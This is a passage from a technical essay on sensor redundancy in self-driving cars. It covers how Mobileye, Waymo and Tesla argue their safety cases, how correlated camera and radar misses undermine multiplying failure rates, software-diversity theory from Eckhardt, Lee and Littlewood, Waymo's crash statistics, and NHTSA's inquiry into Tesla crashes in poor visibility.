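Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, made the same case with a target of one sensing failure in 10^7 hours. If each channel fails once in 10^4 hours, he argued, both fail together once in 10^8 hours, and a fleet of 100 cars could confirm the rate for one channel in a few months. He called the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of one injury accident in 50,000 hours for human drivers, it would be 2,000 times safer.

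The result of squaring a failure rate depends on the unit of time. If each sensor fails once in 10^4 hours, squaring the hourly rate gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. Squaring the same rate expressed per minute, one failure in 600,000 minutes, gives one joint failure in about six billion hours, which makes the same car look 60 times safer.

The way out is to count dangerous situations, because the channels can only miss a danger together when there is one. Suppose the car meets n dangerous situations an hour and the channels miss each one independently. If each channel's safety-critical miss rate is p per hour, it misses a fraction p/n of the situations. Both miss a fraction (p/n)², and multiplying by n situations an hour gives a joint rate of

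p²/n

So c, calculated from hourly rates, is 1/n. In city traffic with ten dangerous situations an hour, c would be 0.1, and multiplying the rates as Mobileye does would overstate the risk. On a quiet motorway where such a situation arises once in a hundred hours, c would be 100 even if neither weather nor anything else made the failures dependent. A team that quotes a value of c therefore has to say what it counted and where the car was driving.

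### Several algorithms in the camera channel

Mobileye also builds redundancy into each channel. In the camera channel, one algorithm recognises vehicles by their appearance in a single image, and another locates them by triangulating between several cameras.

Triangulation works without identifying the object. It could detect a fridge like the one that the network in van Dijk and de Croon's test treated as flat road, as long as the surface has enough detail to match between the images. Recognition can help when a surface has little detail to match, such as the blank side of a white van.

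Neither algorithm can find an obstacle that the images don't show. Suppose that mud, glare or fog makes the images useless in one of every 100,000 encounters with an obstacle, and that each algorithm misses one obstacle in a thousand when the images are good. With one algorithm, the camera channel misses about 101 obstacles in 100,000. If a second algorithm fails independently and the channel accepts a detection from either, it misses about 1.1. A third independent algorithm would reduce this to about 1.0001, because it would also miss the obstacle when the images are useless.

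The improvement from 101 to 1.1 is still very large and makes the camera channel much easier to validate. But it may do little to reduce how often the camera and radar both miss an obstacle. In another invented example, each channel misses 100 of 100,000 obstacles. Of the camera's misses, 90 involve unfamiliar objects and ten happen in heavy rain. The radar misses five of the same obstacles, all in the rain.

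| | Before the second algorithm | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 100 | 10 |
| Radar misses | 100 | 100 |
| Joint misses | 5 | 5 |
| Dependence factor c | 50 | 500 |

The second algorithm finds all 90 unfamiliar objects, so the camera's miss rate falls to a tenth of its previous value. The number of joint misses stays the same, so c rises from 50 to 500. A team that kept using the value of c it measured before the update would report only a tenth of the car's actual joint misses. A measured value of c applies only to the versions of the two channels it was measured on, and engineers can raise c by fixing faults that the channels did not share.

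Extra algorithms reduce joint misses when they find obstacles that the radar is also likely to miss. A second algorithm that detected pedestrians in dim, blurred images would probably prevent more joint misses than one that recognised fridges, even if it removed fewer camera misses.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but it can fail for a question such as where the lane is, because three channels may each place the lane in a different position. At a company event in 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz presented a more general scheme, which Mobileye calls *primary-guardian-fallback*.

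The primary system plans a path for the car, and the guardian only checks whether that path is safe. If the path passes the check, the car follows it. If it fails, the car follows the path of a third system, the fallback.

In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. When the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows their shared result. When they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must match one of them because there are only two possible results. For yes-or-no decisions, the scheme is therefore the same as a two-of-three vote.

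With more than two possible answers, the car ends up on an unsafe path in one of these cases:

- the primary's path is unsafe and the guardian approves it;
- the primary's path is unsafe, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's path is unsafe too;
- the primary's path is safe, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback's path is unsafe.

The car follows an unsafe path only if at least two systems are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most p and every pair satisfies the 2017 condition, the chance of this is again at most 3cp². The scheme extends the multiplication of error rates to decisions that a vote can't settle, but it still needs an upper bound on c.

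It also suits radar. A radar can't detect lane markings, so it would be hard to plan a path with one, but it can check whether a proposed path runs into something solid. But radar and lidar are now separate systems, whereas True Redundancy put them in one channel, so anyone who uses the bound has to limit the dependence between radar and lidar as well as between each of them and the camera.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, whose comfort channel derives safety constraints from a fusion of all the sensors and takes account of them. Each sensor channel also supplies its own safety constraints, and if the car violates two or more of these, it switches to a safe fallback path. BMW uses fusion for a comfortable ride and keeps the channels separate for the safety check, much as Shashua recommended in 2018.

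The framework also cites a rule from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Engineers may divide a strict requirement between channels and develop each channel to a less strict level, but only if each one meets the original requirement by itself. A radar that discards stationary vehicles would not qualify as a backup for detecting them, however rarely it failed at its other tasks.

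### Mobileye's products and published figures

Mobileye began developing its own imaging radar in 2018 to provide redundancy. In 2023, the company said that such radars could form a 360-degree system independent of the cameras and replace more expensive lidar in hands-free driver assistance. Mobileye (2025) reported the first outside order for the radar, from an unnamed carmaker. The carmaker plans to use it from 2028 for Level 3 driving on highways, in which the driver may look away from the road.

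The products that Mobileye sells as complete systems use radar in different ways:

| Product | Sensors | Who watches the road | Role of the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surround ADAS | Cameras and radars | The driver | Sensor fusion with the cameras |
| Chauffeur | Cameras, imaging radars, a front lidar | The car, in approved conditions | Second channel, together with lidar |
| Drive, in the VW ID. Buzz AD | 13 cameras, five imaging radars, nine lidars | The car | Second channel, together with lidar |

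Of the products whose sensors Mobileye listed in January 2026, Surround ADAS is the only one that combines cameras and radar without lidar. One chip processes and fuses data from up to 11 sensors, and the driver has to keep watching the road at speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. Because the driver is the backup, the product doesn't test whether camera and radar miss rates multiply.

Mobileye's Chauffeur adds a second perception system, with radar and lidar, to the camera-based SuperVision system. Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* is the source for the sensor counts for the ID. Buzz AD, Volkswagen's robotaxi van. None of the three products drives unsupervised with radar alone as its second channel.

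Mobileye's target has changed as well. In 2020 Shashua ruled out cars that were merely as safe as human drivers. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) required both a time between failures "at least as good as human statistics" and the elimination of unreasonable risk. They argued that an average isn't enough, because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers and society also expects drivers to take care.

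Multiplication would hardly be necessary if the first requirement were the only one. A team could show one injury accident in 50,000 hours by testing the complete system for 150,000 failure-free hours, without assuming anything about c. But that requirement is a minimum. Shashua told Carrier Management (2024) that a car whose driver may use a phone needs a much longer time between failures than a human has, and the saving from multiplication still matters for a target like that.

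All these figures are targets or estimates of how much testing a target would require. Neither the 2017 paper nor Mobileye's descriptions of True Redundancy give measured miss rates for the camera and radar-lidar channels or a measured value of c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a ceiling and argue that it is reasonable. When Mobileye (2022) presented its first cars with both channels, it said only that the design was "believed" to increase the time between failures, and offered a 40-minute drive through Jerusalem as a demonstration.

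Mobileye's early test programme could not have measured c because it ran one fleet with cameras and another with radar and lidar. This was a sensible way to find out whether each channel could drive alone, but the two fleets never recorded the same obstacle at the same moment, so nobody could calculate from their data how often both channels would have missed it. Driver-assistance recordings that contain only camera data have the same limitation, however many miles they cover.

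Cars with both channels can supply the missing data, and many more may soon be on the road. Innoviz (2026), which supplies the lidars for Drive, says that Mobileye plans to start its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 with about 100 vehicles, and to expand it to about 17,000 over the following five years. If each car drove five hours a day, the full fleet would take just under five years to log the 150 million hours needed to test Shashua's 2020 target directly.

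## The case that failures cannot be assumed independent

Mobileye's argument requires a low upper bound on c, which its engineers justify by the channels' different physics and software. Software reliability researchers have known since the 1980s that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. Even if two teams never communicate, their systems tend to fail in the same situations, because some situations are harder for everyone.

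### Hard situations and the variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out at NASA for critical software such as flight control, where several teams write programs to the same specification. They imagine the whole population of programs that such teams might write. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ(x) the difficulty of x. Its average over the inputs that arise in use is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input:

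p = E[θ]

Now pick two programs at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Because the teams worked separately, knowing that one program fails on x does not change the chance that the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where the second step is just the definition of variance. Since a variance is never negative, the joint failure rate is at least p², and it equals p² only if all inputs are equally hard. Dividing by p² gives the dependence factor:

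c = 1 + Var(θ) / p²

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and each condition applies half the time, so each coin lands tails in half of all tosses. Although neither coin influences the other, both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

The same calculation works for a camera and a radar if x is a driving situation. Suppose that a car meets one dangerous situation an hour, and that each channel misses it with probability 10^-6 in 99% of hours and 10^-3 in the hard 1%. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within each kind of hour. Then

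p = 0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

P(both miss) = 0.99 × (10^-6)² + 0.01 × (10^-3)² ≈ 10^-8

The product p² is about 1.2 × 10^-10, so c is about 83. The pair's failure rate is ten times the target of 10^-9 per hour, though it would be comfortably below the target if the two sensors failed independently.

A radar miss makes a camera miss more likely here because it suggests that the hour is a hard one. Hard hours produce 91% of the radar's misses, so a miss raises the chance that the hour is hard from 1% to 91%. The camera's chance of missing the same danger therefore rises from about one in 91,000 to about one in 1,100.

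Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs make only one program in ten fail. A typical program then fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with this distribution, achieving that takes 17 programs. For a system that fails only when both of two programs fail, the same distribution gives a c of about 145. Because c depends on how much difficulty varies compared with its average, when the average is tiny, a few moderately hard situations are enough to make c large, even if none is very hard.

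### From programs to sensors

Two pieces of hardware in the same environment may not fail independently. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, discusses a model of this that Hughes published in 1987. The example is an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is sufficient. Some environments are more stressful than others, so if one pump fails to start, the other is more likely to fail too. Hughes counts maintenance as part of the environment, so a camera and a radar on a car that nobody cleans would share a stressful environment even in good weather.

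These results are averages over many possible programs or components. Two particular programs may have faults in entirely different places and never fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge. For a specific pair of channels A and B, Littlewood and colleagues give an exact formula:

P(both miss) = p_A · p_B + Cov(A, B)

Here A and B record, as yes or no, whether each channel missed. The formula holds for any two channels, however engineers built them, but calculating a result requires knowing the covariance. The difficulty argument shows that separate development doesn't justify setting the covariance to zero, but it can't provide the value for a particular car. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence.

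In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But Salako and Strigini (2013) warn that experimental evidence on diverse designs is limited and hard to generalise, especially to highly reliable systems. This is also a reason for caution about expecting severe dependence.

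### What a small correlation does to the amount of testing

Gottschalk and colleagues start from the covariance too, but they express it as the correlation ρ. A yes-or-no variable that equals one with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. If both channels have the same miss rate, this gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

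so when p is small, the earlier formula for c becomes

c ≈ 1 + ρ/p

If each channel misses a danger with probability p = 10^-5 per hour, and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.01, both miss a danger together about once in ten million hours. That is about 1,000 times as often (c ≈ 1,000) as if they failed independently, which would be once in ten billion hours.

Gottschalk and colleagues call a correlation of 0.01 extremely weak and say that correlations this low are "rarely found in nature". They cite nothing for this, and it is probably too pessimistic for rare events. In the example with hard hours, the correlation is only about 0.0009, although the same 1% of hours causes most of the misses in both channels. Nor is 0.01 weak for channels that each miss one in 100,000 dangers. When the radar has missed a danger, the camera's chance of missing it too is roughly ρ + p, where ρ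 is the correlation and p is each channel's miss rate. At a correlation of 0.01, the camera therefore misses about one in a hundred of the dangers that the radar misses.

Their calculation of the test data needed shows how much even small values of ρ matter. In their best case, the car may cause one death per five billion kilometres through a perception error. They want 95% confidence for the whole car, which means 97.5% for each channel. They label one frame every ten metres and give each channel its own test set. The frame counts in the first and last rows below are theirs, and the rest follows from their formulas.

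| Correlation ρ | Highest allowed p per km | Dependence factor c | Labelled frames, both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 1 | 52.2 million |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 52 | 376 million |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10^-7 | 5,000 | 3.7 billion |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10^-8 | 500,000 | 36.9 billion |

Testing the whole car directly would take 1.5 trillion frames. Using two channels reduces that by a factor of almost 29,000 if their failures are independent, but by a factor of only about 41 if the correlation between them is 0.01. At the lowest price per frame, the labels would cost about 40 million euros in the independent case and 29 billion in the correlated one. A third channel would help, but not enough, since the estimated number of frames is about 1.5 million under independence and still about five billion if the correlations are 0.01.

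Some details of the calculation are questionable. A camera and a radar on the same car could share labelled recordings, which would halve every number in the last column. The figure of 52.2 million also depends on squaring a failure rate per kilometre. Squaring the rate per ten-metre frame would give 5.2 million, just as squaring rates per minute and per hour gave different results for Weast's figures. Neither correction changes the main result, that redundancy saves a great deal of testing only if ρ is about as small as p.

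This looks much worse than the calculation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, in which a c of 100 made the test only ten times longer. Both calculations are correct, but they hold different quantities constant as the channels improve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues fix c, so halving both miss rates cuts the joint rate to a quarter. Gottschalk and colleagues fix ρ, so when p is much smaller than ρ, halving both miss rates only halves the joint rate.

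Whether it is more accurate to hold c or ρ fixed depends on how engineers improve the channels. If they cut both channels' miss rates tenfold in every situation, hard or easy, holding c fixed is correct. In the example with hard hours, c stays at 83, ρ falls to about 0.00009, and the joint miss rate falls by a factor of a hundred. But if they only remove faults that the channels don't share, as in the example of the second camera algorithm, even holding ρ fixed is too optimistic.

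Littlewood raises the same question about the *β-factor*, a standard measure in hardware reliability. It is the probability that when one channel fails, the others also fail from a common cause, so for rare failures it plays nearly the same role as ρ. He cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 from data on redundant hardware, but these probably don't carry over to a camera and a radar, which have much less in common than two pumps do. Engineers usually treat β as constant, but Littlewood points out that it may rise as individual channels become more reliable. He found little hard evidence either way.

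### What a camera and a radar share

The difficulty argument covers situations that make each channel more likely to miss, but a common cause can also be a single event that makes both miss at once. If such an event happens with probability q in an hour, the joint miss rate is at least q, however good the channels are otherwise. When p is 10^-5, one such event in ten million hours raises c to about 1,000.

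Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. The table below divides shared causes of failure into narrower categories and adds some that arise outside the sensors. The examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

| Common cause | How both channels could fail | Cars affected |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A cloudburst blurs the image and weakens the echo | Every car in the storm |
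| Mounting | Heavy luggage lifts the front of the car and tilts both sensors upwards | One car |
| Power | A dip in the supply voltage restarts both sensors | One car |
| Clock | A wrong time stamp puts a crossing cyclist where she was half a second ago | One car, or all cars with the same clock software |
| Calibration | A workshop aligns both sensors to the same misplaced target | Every car from that workshop |
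| Map | Both channels discard objects outside the mapped road, and the map lacks a new lane | Every car with that map |
| Training labels | Both networks learn from labels on camera images, which omit people the annotators couldn't see in the dark | The whole fleet |
| Design assumptions | Both specifications ignore objects under 30 centimetres tall, including a person lying in the road | The whole fleet |
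| Later software | The planner discards an obstacle that both channels reported | The whole fleet |

Power supply faults are probably less dangerous than they look, because a car can notice that a sensor has stopped sending data and pull over. The car may not notice a misaligned sensor, which keeps sending plausible data. It may also fail to notice a wrong map or a missing label, and either error can affect thousands of cars at once.

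According to Possenti and colleagues, hardware, calibration and software faults belong under ISO 26262, while environmental interference belongs under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. A safety team that analyses faults and interference separately could overlook combinations of the two, such as a slightly misaligned radar that works well enough in dry weather but misses a pedestrian in rain.

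Shared design assumptions are hard to deal with because separating the teams can also make mistakes harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because separate teams would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Two car teams that don't talk are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, but also less likely to discover that a height limit given to both is wrong.

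Later software adds a separate term to the rate at which the car overlooks obstacles:

cp² + s

where s is the rate at which later software discards a real obstacle. If p is 10^-5 and c is 1, the first term is 10^-10. A planner that discards a real obstacle once in 100 million hours makes the total a hundred times larger. Saxena (2021), in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a presentation from the chip maker NVIDIA, has this structure in its diagram of a dual system, where two complete systems feed one shared control stage. Saxena recommends different designs for the two systems, so that a design error in one is not repeated in the other, but an error in the shared stage would still affect both.

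### Channels that find different situations hard

The best reply to Eckhardt and Lee also comes from software reliability. Their model assumes that both programs come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

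P(both fail) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the situations that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In that case, c is less than 1, and multiplying the miss rates overstates the risk that both miss.

The theoretical reason to pair a camera with a radar instead of a second camera is that different situations are hard for each. Darkness and glare are hard only for the camera, and a stopped truck in clear daylight is hard mainly for an older radar.

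Pairing the camera with radar helps more when their hard hours coincide less often. In the table below, each channel again misses with probability 10^-3 in its hard hours, which make up 1% of all hours, and 10^-6 in the rest, but the camera's hard hours may differ from the radar's.

| Camera's hard hours that are also hard for the radar | Joint miss rate per hour | c |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10^-8 | 83 |
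| One in ten | 1.0 × 10^-9 | 8.4 |
| One in a hundred | 1.2 × 10^-10 | 1 |
| None | 2.1 × 10^-11 | 0.17 |

In the table, the joint miss rate falls tenfold when the two sensors' hard hours are mostly different, which is a large gain. But c falls to 1 only if no more than one in a hundred of the camera's hard hours is also hard for the radar, which is the overlap that chance alone would produce. Any condition that is hard for both sensors, such as heavy rain or a distant pedestrian, raises the overlap above that level. Conditions that are hard only for the camera, such as darkness and glare, can't offset much of this increase, because nearly all the joint misses come from the few hours that are hard for both.

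A mixed pair has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the joint miss rate of a camera and a radar is at most the geometric mean of the rates for two separately developed cameras and two separately developed radars. If each of those same-sensor pairs would miss a danger together once in 100 million hours, the camera and radar would do so no more often than that.

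That comparison assumes a radar about as good as the camera. If the radar instead missed a danger once in a thousand hours, the pair would miss 1.1 × 10^-8 dangers per hour even with completely independent misses. That is slightly more than the two similar channels in the first row of the table, so a weak radar can reduce misses less than a good second camera would, even if its blind spots are entirely different.

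The argument that radar and cameras fail differently has to hold for their software as well as their sensors. Engineers call it *functional diversity* when two systems do the same job by different physical principles, as when an aircraft measures its speed with different kinds of instruments. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this reduces correlation among physical failures, but they argue that the benefit doesn't automatically extend to design faults in the processing. For example, a child half hidden behind a parked van is a hard case for developers of both radar and camera software, and both may have few examples to train on. Littlewood and colleagues therefore want positive evidence for any claim of low correlation. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in one experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the later review calls that case rather contrived.

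Cameras and radars rely on different physics, which is a better reason to expect them to fail differently than writing two programs in different languages would be. But this difference mainly affects failures caused by the environment, and doesn't address failures caused by training labels, maps or design assumptions that the two may share.

The benefit also depends on the rule that combines the channels. Littlewood and Miller found no simple method for choosing the best design under a two-of-three vote, and diversity can even make such a vote worse. Suppose that fog defeats the camera and the lidar, a cloudburst defeats the camera and the radar, and a mirror-like surface turned at an angle defeats the radar and the lidar. If the three conditions are equally common and nothing else causes misses, each channel fails in two of them but the vote fails in all three, so the vote misses obstacles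 50% more often than any single channel does. Under the either-channel rule, the same three channels would miss nothing, because one of them always reports the obstacle, but the car would have to react to false detections from all three.

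## The case for one fused model, and the case for cameras alone

Voting and the either-channel rule both combine finished lists of obstacles. Waymo instead combines the data from its cameras, lidars and radars inside one model, and Tesla finds obstacles with cameras alone. Neither company multiplies the miss rates of separate channels, so a high value of c doesn't directly undermine either safety case.

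### How fusion can find an obstacle that is faint in every sensor

Separate channels discard weak detections before the vote, whereas early fusion keeps them. Suppose one patch of road in a thousand contains an obstacle, and the camera, lidar and radar each pick up a faint signal from the same patch. Each signal is 30 times as likely if an obstacle is there as if the patch is empty. By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 30.

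| Signals combined | Odds of an obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One sensor | 30 to 999 | 3% |
| Two sensors | 900 to 999 | 47% |
| Three sensors | 27,000 to 999 | 96% |

If each channel reports an obstacle only when it assigns a probability above 50%, no channel reports this one, so even the either-channel rule misses it. A model that combines all three signals can assign the obstacle a probability of 96%.

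This calculation assumes the sensors produce false signals independently. If spray from a truck tends to cause faint signals in all three at once, the second and third signals raise the odds by much less than a factor of 30. Fusion therefore has an independence problem too. A trained network can learn how often false signals coincide, but only in conditions its training data cover.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, described the company's design in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, which Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) quotes. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into features. According to Waymo (2025), another network, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, then combines the features over time and produces a list of objects and other data for the planning software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from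 Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the car treats its detailed map as another input, a "prior". In the example above, the map would change the starting odds, so an error in it could bias the model before any sensor data arrive.

Dolgov has also described a car that detected a pedestrian behind a city bus from laser light reflected by their feet, according to PodRocket's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026). The example shows that software can use very weak evidence, though here it came from one sensor.

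At Startup School he said that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because the combined view is far better than any one sensor's. But in one of his own examples, a car with a tree branch stuck over a sensor used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Waymo (2026) writes that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. The sensors in Waymo's cars do cover for one another, but a single model combines their data, so there are no separate channels to test.

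In the other cases Electrek describes, such as a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm and children chasing dogs across an unlit street, the lidar shows what the camera can't. None of these cases depends on the radar, so they are good evidence for adding an active sensor to cameras but only indirect evidence for using cameras and radar without lidar.

### What Waymo gives up by fusing early

Engineers can look for weaknesses in a fused model by switching off its radar input and measuring how often it misses obstacles, then doing the same with its cameras. But multiplying the two miss rates doesn't give the miss rate of the complete model. The complete model may find an obstacle that both reduced versions miss. It may also miss one that a reduced version finds, if a misleading input outweighs a correct one.

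Waymo therefore has to establish the miss rate of the whole model directly, without the reduced testing that Mobileye expects from checking each channel alone. Retraining the fused stage can also change how the model uses every sensor, which makes earlier test results for all of them less reliable. In practice, Shashua's complaint about fusion is about these testing problems.

Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president of onboard software who wrote the ten lessons, shares part of this concern. He told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road can't "hit refresh". In his post, he favours a few large models over many specialised ones, but rejects a single network that turns pixels directly into steering commands, because engineers can't easily tell how such a network reaches its decisions.

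Waymo's answer is a separate validation layer in the car that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. This resembles the guardian in Mobileye's scheme, except that Mobileye's guardian has its own sensor. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the list of objects its fused model produces makes safety checks possible while the car drives. If the validation layer relies on that list, it can stop the car from steering into a cyclist the model has found, but not one the model has missed. Detecting the missed cyclist would require separate perception.

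Waymo uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. It also uses an AI system called the Critic to look for bad driving in both simulated and real journeys. But Thirumalai writes that there is no substitute for driving without a human in the car. Much of the public case for Waymo's design therefore rests on its crash record.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The 95% intervals below are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row and treat the human benchmark as exact.

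| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, at an intersection with another vehicle | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

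The result for injuries is solid. The result for serious injuries is also impressive, but its exact size is uncertain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo describes it as 20 times fewer, and a fourth crash would have made it about 14 times fewer. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo drives, weighted toward the districts its cars use most. It leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

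Waymo's peer-reviewed evidence covers less driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison over 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent than the benchmark, and those involving cyclists were 82% less frequent. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction for suspected serious injuries. The later figures are similar and use the same methods, but they include the miles from the earlier paper. Analysts have pointed out another limit, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

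Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the table. They include crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo car from behind, which better perception can do little to prevent. If the Waymo car braked for an object that wasn't there, its perception could have caused the crash, but the counts don't separate such crashes from the others.

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that a car with a fused model can be much safer than human drivers, but it is little evidence of how much of that safety comes from fusion. Every mile combined several types of sensor with Waymo's maps, planning software and choice of roads. The record therefore doesn't establish Thirumalai's claim that, after 200 million miles, the data clearly show that cameras aren't enough. A more direct test would be to train a version of the model on camera data alone, run it on the same recordings, and count the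 obstacles that only the full model finds.

### Why Tesla removed its radars

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* recounts the two main reasons given by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, which are that people drive with their eyes and that radar lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio. He later argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, because when a radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to choose which reading to use.

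The noise argument was reasonable for the radars then common in cars, which couldn't reliably tell a stopped truck from a bridge. If a camera channel handles both well, adding such a radar might reduce accuracy.

But that is an argument against poor radars, and Musk may have seen it that way too. The Chinese outlet 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), reports that he wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. The article relies on earlier press reports, so both claims are less certain than a public statement would be. Imaging radars, which do measure height, are now available.

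Tesla also argues from the size of its fleet. In one post, it said that its cars drive half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and that this prepares them for any situation "no matter how rare". At that pace, the fleet drives about 206 million miles a day and would match Waymo's entire driverless distance in 32 hours. This is an advantage for finding rare scenes to train on. But people drive or supervise nearly all of those miles, and if a driver brakes for something the cameras missed, the miss enters the data only if Tesla recognises what happened.

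Dolgov accepts that human drivers prove sight can be enough. He calls cameras alone a "very reasonable" choice for matching human performance or helping a human driver. But he says their safety curve "flattens out way too early" for a car that has to be much safer than people.

This would happen for the reason that limits Mobileye's extra camera algorithms: some images don't show the obstacle. Let q be the proportion of encounters with such images, and m the miss rate in the others. The camera's miss rate is then

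p = q + (1 − q)m

Better training lowers m but leaves q unchanged. If q is one in 10,000, lowering m from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts p to about a ninth. Lowering m from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 cuts p only from 2 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. A company that predicted the second improvement from the first would badly overestimate it.

Ram Machness, who runs the radar maker Arbe, makes the same point in Motor1's *Tesla a supprimé le radar, mais certains veulent le rétablir*, saying that better AI can't restore data the sensor never captured. Both men have a stake in the conclusion, and neither gives a measured value of q.

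Tesla can lower q without adding a sensor. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. This could work if the raw measurements still contain detail that ordinary image processing discards. It would be less useful in thick dust or fog, where little of the light from the obstacle reaches the camera. In those conditions, the car can slow down or prompt the driver to take over, as long as it detects that its cameras are unreliable.

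### The inquiry into crashes in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars recognise poor visibility. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. When Tesla moved to cameras alone in 2021, it added software that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

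NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents are under review. In the crashes NHTSA has examined, the software either failed to detect common causes of poor visibility, such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

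Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data.

These crashes illustrate common-cause failure in a car that has only cameras. FSD's second channel is the driver, who depends partly on the car's warnings. If the software judges visibility from the same images that it searches for obstacles, one patch of glare can hide a vehicle and also keep the software from recognizing that the camera's view is blocked. A radar could reveal the problem by detecting a vehicle where the camera shows none.

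A radar might not have prevented the nine crashes, since an older one might have filtered out the vehicle ahead if it was stationary. The miss rate is also unknown, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in similar conditions or how often drivers prevented a crash.

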